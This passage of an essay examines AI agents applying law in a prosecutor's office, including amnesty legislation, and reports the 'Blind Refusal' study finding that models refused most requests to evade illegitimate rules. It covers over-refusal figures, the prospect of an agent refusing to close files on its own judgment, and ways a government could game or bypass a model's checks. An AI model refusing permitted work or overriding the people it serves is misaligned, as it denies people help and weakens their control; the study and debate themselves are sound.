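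AI systems could also help disguise a self-amnesty. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents can already both write and interpret legislation. A ministry with access to the model that prosecutors use could submit draft after draft until the model no longer flagged a problem. Keeping the test secret would make this harder, but a government office that applies the law by secret criteria creates a rule-of-law problem of its own.

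The government can also choose which databases the agent searches, tell it that a court has already approved the act, or replace it with a more obedient model. It can divide the work so that one agent sorts files by date, another fills in a form and a third sends the letters, and none of them has enough information to recognise an amnesty.

A legal requirement that government agents follow the law would not prevent this, because the legislature that passed the amnesty could repeal the requirement. A constitutional rule would last longer. A rule that a foreign company wrote into the model would also last longer, but the company would then be limiting what an elected parliament can do.

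### Can models tell legitimate rules from illegitimate ones?

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested whether language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, take account of a rule's legitimacy in *Blind Refusal* (2026). They used a model to write 1,290 short requests from people who wanted help breaking a rule, for example a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Some of the rules were just. In other cases, the body that made the rule had no right to make it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords.

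The study tested the requests on 18 versions of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model judged whether each answer gave the user practical help and whether it considered the defect in the rule. Two human reviewers checked a sample and agreed almost perfectly with the judge about which answers helped.

The models helped with 24.6 per cent of the defective rules and 4.2 per cent of the just ones. They did somewhat better when the rule-maker was illegitimate, helping in 32.9 per cent of cases. Who made a rule therefore makes some difference to the models, but they still declined to help about two thirds of the people facing an illegitimate authority.

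The models often noticed the problem. By the judge's count, they discussed the defect in 57.5 per cent of the defective cases and in more than half of their refusals. These figures are probably too high, because the human reviewers found that the judge gave models credit for such discussion too readily.

Results also varied by model. Grok 4 helped against 58 per cent of defective rules but also against a third of just ones, so it was more permissive overall and not much better at telling them apart. The GPT-5.4 models helped against at most 10.8 per cent of defective rules. Claude and Gemini models considered most consistently whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often against defective rules and refused to help against just ones.

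The experiment did not include amnesties, and its results apply only partly to the prosecutor's office. A user who wants to evade censorship asks the model to break a rule, whereas a chief prosecutor asks it to carry one out. If models tend to side with a rule even after noticing its defects, an agent might describe the defects of the National Harmony Act and still close all 340 files. But a model that has learned to be cautious about torture might instead refuse to work on the files. The experiment cannot show which is more likely.

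The researchers also deliberately left out difficult cases. They kept only rules whose injustice a moderate, impartial person would recognise at once, so a law as contested as Spain's amnesty would not qualify. They gave the models the relevant facts in the request, whereas an agent would have to find out for itself who controlled the vote.

A better evaluation would give models pairs of invented amnesties that differ in one fact, such as whether the officers' party held a majority or whether a beneficiary had to confess. If a model's answers changed with the relevant fact but not when only the country's name changed, this would be evidence that it was applying a test. Real amnesties would be less useful because the model's training data may include the fact that Fujimori's was a self-amnesty and South Africa's was not.

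### Should an AI system judge a statute at all?

The objection to letting AI systems judge laws is about authority as well as accuracy, since nobody elected the model or the company that trained it. Roberto Gargarella objected to a few foreign judges overruling an amnesty that Uruguay's voters had twice upheld. Those judges had at least heard both sides and published their reasons. A company whose model refused to process Spain's amnesty would be taking sides on an issue that divides Spaniards, probably without having considered the Spanish case.

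But an agent that applies every statute also affects the outcome. Kolt and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right for people to break a law, and think that AI systems that never resist any law could cause even harder problems. At the workshop, some participants proposed that agents should owe duties beyond the person instructing them, perhaps to the public or the constitution. An agent in the prosecutor's office would then have to consider the families of the 41 victims. This is attractive because the grantor test leaves them out, but a duty to everyone gives the agent little guidance when people's interests conflict.

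A more modest task for the agent would be to notice when a person must decide. Before any amnesty exists, a country could adopt a rule that software may prepare to close a case about a grave crime but may not close it. A named official would have to sign after a waiting period, and the victims' families would receive notice in time to go to court. The agent would then only need to identify the type of crime, which it can usually do from the file.

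The grantor test could then help the agent choose which official to send a file to. In the invented country, a chief prosecutor appointed by the governing party should not make the final decision on files about that party's officers, so the agent would send those files to a judge. The membership version is good enough for this purpose despite its many false alarms, because an unnecessary referral takes some of a judge's time but does not annul anybody's amnesty.

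This arrangement fails if the beneficiaries of the amnesty also control the judges. The AI system could then more easily justify refusing to close the files, because it would have no independent authority to ask. But a government that controls its courts can also replace the system, so the system is least likely to be able to refuse in the cases that most justify it.
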